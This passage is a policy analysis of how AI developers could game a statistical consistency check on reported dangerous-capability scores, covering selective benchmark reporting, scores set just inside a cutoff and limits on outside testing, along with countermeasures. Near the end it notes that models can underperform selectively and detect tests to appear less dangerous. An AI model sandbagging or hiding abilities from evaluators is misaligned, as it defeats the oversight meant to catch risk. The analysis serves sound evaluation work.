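A developer can get the same effect with accurate scores by choosing which benchmarks enter the index. Publishing only the ten weakest of 20 results, as in the earlier example, lowers the expected risk score by about 9 percentage points. Developers have already selected results to raise their scores, as with their private variants on Arena.

A developer could choose which benchmarks to report. This has fewer drawbacks for the developer than understating results, especially if it can advertise one set of benchmarks and submit another for the check. In that case, the mismatch between the two sets would be a visible sign of selective reporting. A list of benchmarks that changes from one release to the next would be another sign, although developers often have to drop tests that have become too easy.

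The choice of measure can matter even more than the choice of benchmarks. 凤凰网科技 gives Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. At 2 percentage points per index point, that 15.5-point gap corresponds to a 31-point difference in expected risk score. A developer that offered only pretraining loss as a predictor could make a model with a lot of reinforcement learning look far weaker than it is without reporting anything false.

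The checker's simplest countermeasure is to commit to a list of tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a fixed public list gives developers a target, so some of the tests should be held out. Even then, the developer could see the held-out questions, because it usually runs the model on its own servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators therefore need privacy just as developers do.

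Another option is to publish a large pool of benchmarks and draw the predictors from it at random after the developer has reported its results, so the developer can't know in advance which scores will matter. This makes the check noisier. If each benchmark alone would misplace the model by about 6 index points in a random direction, an average of five would still be off by about 2.7, which is 5 percentage points of expected risk score. Combined with the ordinary scatter of 6 points, that gives a total of about 8, and the share of honest developers below −10 rises from 5% to 11%. Drawing ten benchmarks instead of five reduces the share to 8%.

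The checker can also fill in missing results with the highest plausible values. Suppose the required list has 15 equally weighted benchmarks, and a developer publishes ten that put its model at 155. Judging by similar models, the other five could each put it as high as 165. Using 165 for those five gives an index of about 158, which raises the expected score from 50% to 57%. A reported risk score of 45% then has a residual of −12 instead of −5, and the check flags it. If the missing results would really put the model at only 157, the developer can clear the flag by publishing them, which would change the residual to about −6.

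Filling in missing results with high values is fair only for a short list of benchmarks that developers know about beforehand and can afford to run. WildScores, the dataset of developer-reported scores, lacks about 90% of the possible results, and filling them all with high values would flag nearly every developer.

### A risk score just inside the line

If the cutoff is public, a developer can report its true general scores alongside the lowest risk score that still passes. Suppose its safety framework requires expensive safeguards for any model that scores at least 65% on the cyber test. Its new model has a true score of 70%, exactly what is expected for its index of 165. If the developer reports 62% instead, it avoids the safeguards, and the residual of −8 is too small to trigger a flag.

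This has no commercial cost, since few customers choose a model for its ability to break into networks. It is also undetectable in a single report, because a residual of −8 is unremarkable. It shows up only across many reports, as a cluster of residuals just above −10.

If developers report honestly and residuals have a scatter of 6 points, about four of 60 models should have residuals between −10 and −7, and about two between −13 and −10. Ten or more between −10 and −7 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Finding none between −13 and −10 as well would strengthen the suspicion of gaming, because developers may have moved the missing models into the higher range.

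Few developers have released enough models for such a test to work on them individually. An honest developer with five models would have only about a 5% chance of two falling between −10 and −7, but among ten such developers, the chance that at least one has this record is 38%.

Bunching can also have a good cause. A developer might run the check on itself, find a residual of −14, improve its elicitation until the residual reaches −9, and then stop. Its score is now more accurate because of the check. The dates and settings of the developer's test runs would help to distinguish this case from one where a developer had a higher score and chose not to report it.

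Bunching also weakens later checks if the reported scores enter the calibration set. If a set of 20 models with honestly reported scores gains 20 more whose developers all report scores 9 points below the line, a line fitted to all 40 is 4.5 points lower (assuming both groups are spread evenly along the index). The next developer can then understate its score by another 4.5 points. Using independent risk scores for the calibration set would prevent this, as would leaving out new developer-reported scores until somebody has confirmed them.

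The checker could also announce that it will draw the cutoff at random between −13 and −7 for each model. A developer with a residual of −9 would then have a one-in-three chance of a flag, and would have to stay at −7 or above to be safe. The share of honest scores that get flagged would rise only slightly, from just under 5% to about 5.5%. The drawback is that the checker may treat two developers with the same residual differently, which both will think unfair.

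A gradual response would weaken the incentive to game the check, though it wouldn't remove it entirely. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) studies rules that leave people with no reason to falsify their scores. A sharp cutoff falls short of that, because raising the residual from −10.5 to −9.5 lets a developer escape every consequence of a flag. The checker might instead send written questions below −4, ask for full test logs below −8 and require an independent retest below −12. About 25% of honest developers would have to answer questions, 9% would have to supply logs and 2% would face a retest. Raising the residual by one point would then make much less difference to a developer.

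### Limiting what outsiders can test

A developer can also prevent the second fit by restricting outside tests. This doesn't change the residual based on the developer's own figures, but it may leave the checker with nothing to compare that residual with. Partial limits can distort the independent index. If a short testing window makes the index 157 instead of 160, the expected risk score is 6 percentage points too low. Safeguards that block test questions can have the same effect.

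A developer that restricts outside testing may lose some favourable publicity, since a model that nobody can test won't lead any independent ranking. But restrictions are easy to defend, because many are imposed for sincere reasons, such as keeping a dangerous model away from attackers. The EU's code of practice also leaves room for them, since it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They also find that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time.

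A developer can influence evaluators without restricting the current test. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes an imaginary evaluator who worries that he won't be invited back if his report is unfavourable. Bak-Coleman argues that the independence guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, can't prevent this. It would help if someone other than the developer chose the evaluators, or if the developer had to agree to several rounds of testing in advance.

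Limits on access are usually detectable, for example from a gap in a leaderboard or a clause in a contract, and evaluators can make them clearer. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew how much was missing.

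Testers without an agreement with the developer need legal protection. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported in February 2025 that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection, and proposed a safe harbour for good-faith research.

If the developer doesn't allow an independent measurement, the checker should record the result as "not checked", even if the residual calculated from the developer's own figures is zero. Calling that a pass would reward developers for refusing access.

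### Should the checker publish its rule?

Publishing the rule lets outsiders find mistakes in it. It also lets a developer contest a flag by showing, for example, that the checker used the wrong checkpoint. Honest developers can run the check on themselves before release, which may reveal that their test budget was too small. A company delayed by a secret rule would have good reason to complain.

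The argument for secrecy is that a developer can't aim for a residual of −9 if it doesn't know that the cutoff is −10. Hardt and colleagues reply that secrecy is not a robust solution, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from its results. If one model passes at −9 and another is flagged at −11, anyone who sees both results knows that the cutoff is between −11 and −9. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models this by having a player called Contestant estimate the hidden rule from examples. In a consistency check, the biggest developers would have the most examples, since they have released the most models. They might also hire the checker's former employees.

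Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may be necessary in some cases. The consistency check probably needs to keep the test questions and the random draw of benchmarks secret, but not the formula, the calibration set or the method for setting the cutoff. A secret cutoff would protect at most a few percentage points, and only for a while, whereas a developer that knows the questions can change its scores by much more. The checker can lodge the list of chosen benchmarks with a third party before the developer reports its scores and publish it afterwards, so nobody can accuse the checker of choosing benchmarks to suit the result.

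A more fundamental objection is that no such rule can work for long. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) criticises AI oversight for relying on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and recommends governing through inquiry instead. This is a strong argument against treating a pass as clearance, but a weaker one against a check that only prompts someone to ask questions, since that is a form of inquiry. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them.

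### When the gap is real

A developer may deliberately leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. If this works, the model will be good at most things and bad at, say, questions about biological weapons. Its residual will be large and negative even though every reported score is true. Flagging such a model is reasonable, but penalising its developer would discourage a useful safety measure.

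Changing the predictor can't show whether a low reported score reflects the model's actual ability. Suppose the developer and an outside tester both put the model's index at 160, and the developer reports 40% on a biology test where the expected score is 60%. The residual is −20 with either index. Better general scores would only make the checker more certain that the reported score is lower than expected.

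The checker needs evidence about the dangerous ability itself. If the developer reported 40% on the biology test and an outsider who repeats it gets 65%, the developer's score was wrong or its elicitation was poor. If the outsider also gets 40%, the developer reported the result accurately, but the model may still have abilities that the test didn't draw out. A developer can make a model underperform selectively, and O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models can detect tests and adjust their answers to appear less dangerous.

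The further training that Larsen and colleagues suggest for auditors could help here. If a small amount of it raises the biology score to 60%, the model probably already had the ability. If the score rises only as fast as it would in a model that had never seen the material, the gap is probably real. The result may still be ambiguous, because the extra training can teach the model something new as well as reveal what it already knew.

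Other scores can also help check a developer's claim that it left dangerous biology out of the training data. Leaving it out should lower the model's scores on closely related harmless biology, at least slightly, and have little effect on its cyber scores. The claim is much easier to verify if the developer records, before training begins, what it will remove and which scores it expects to fall.
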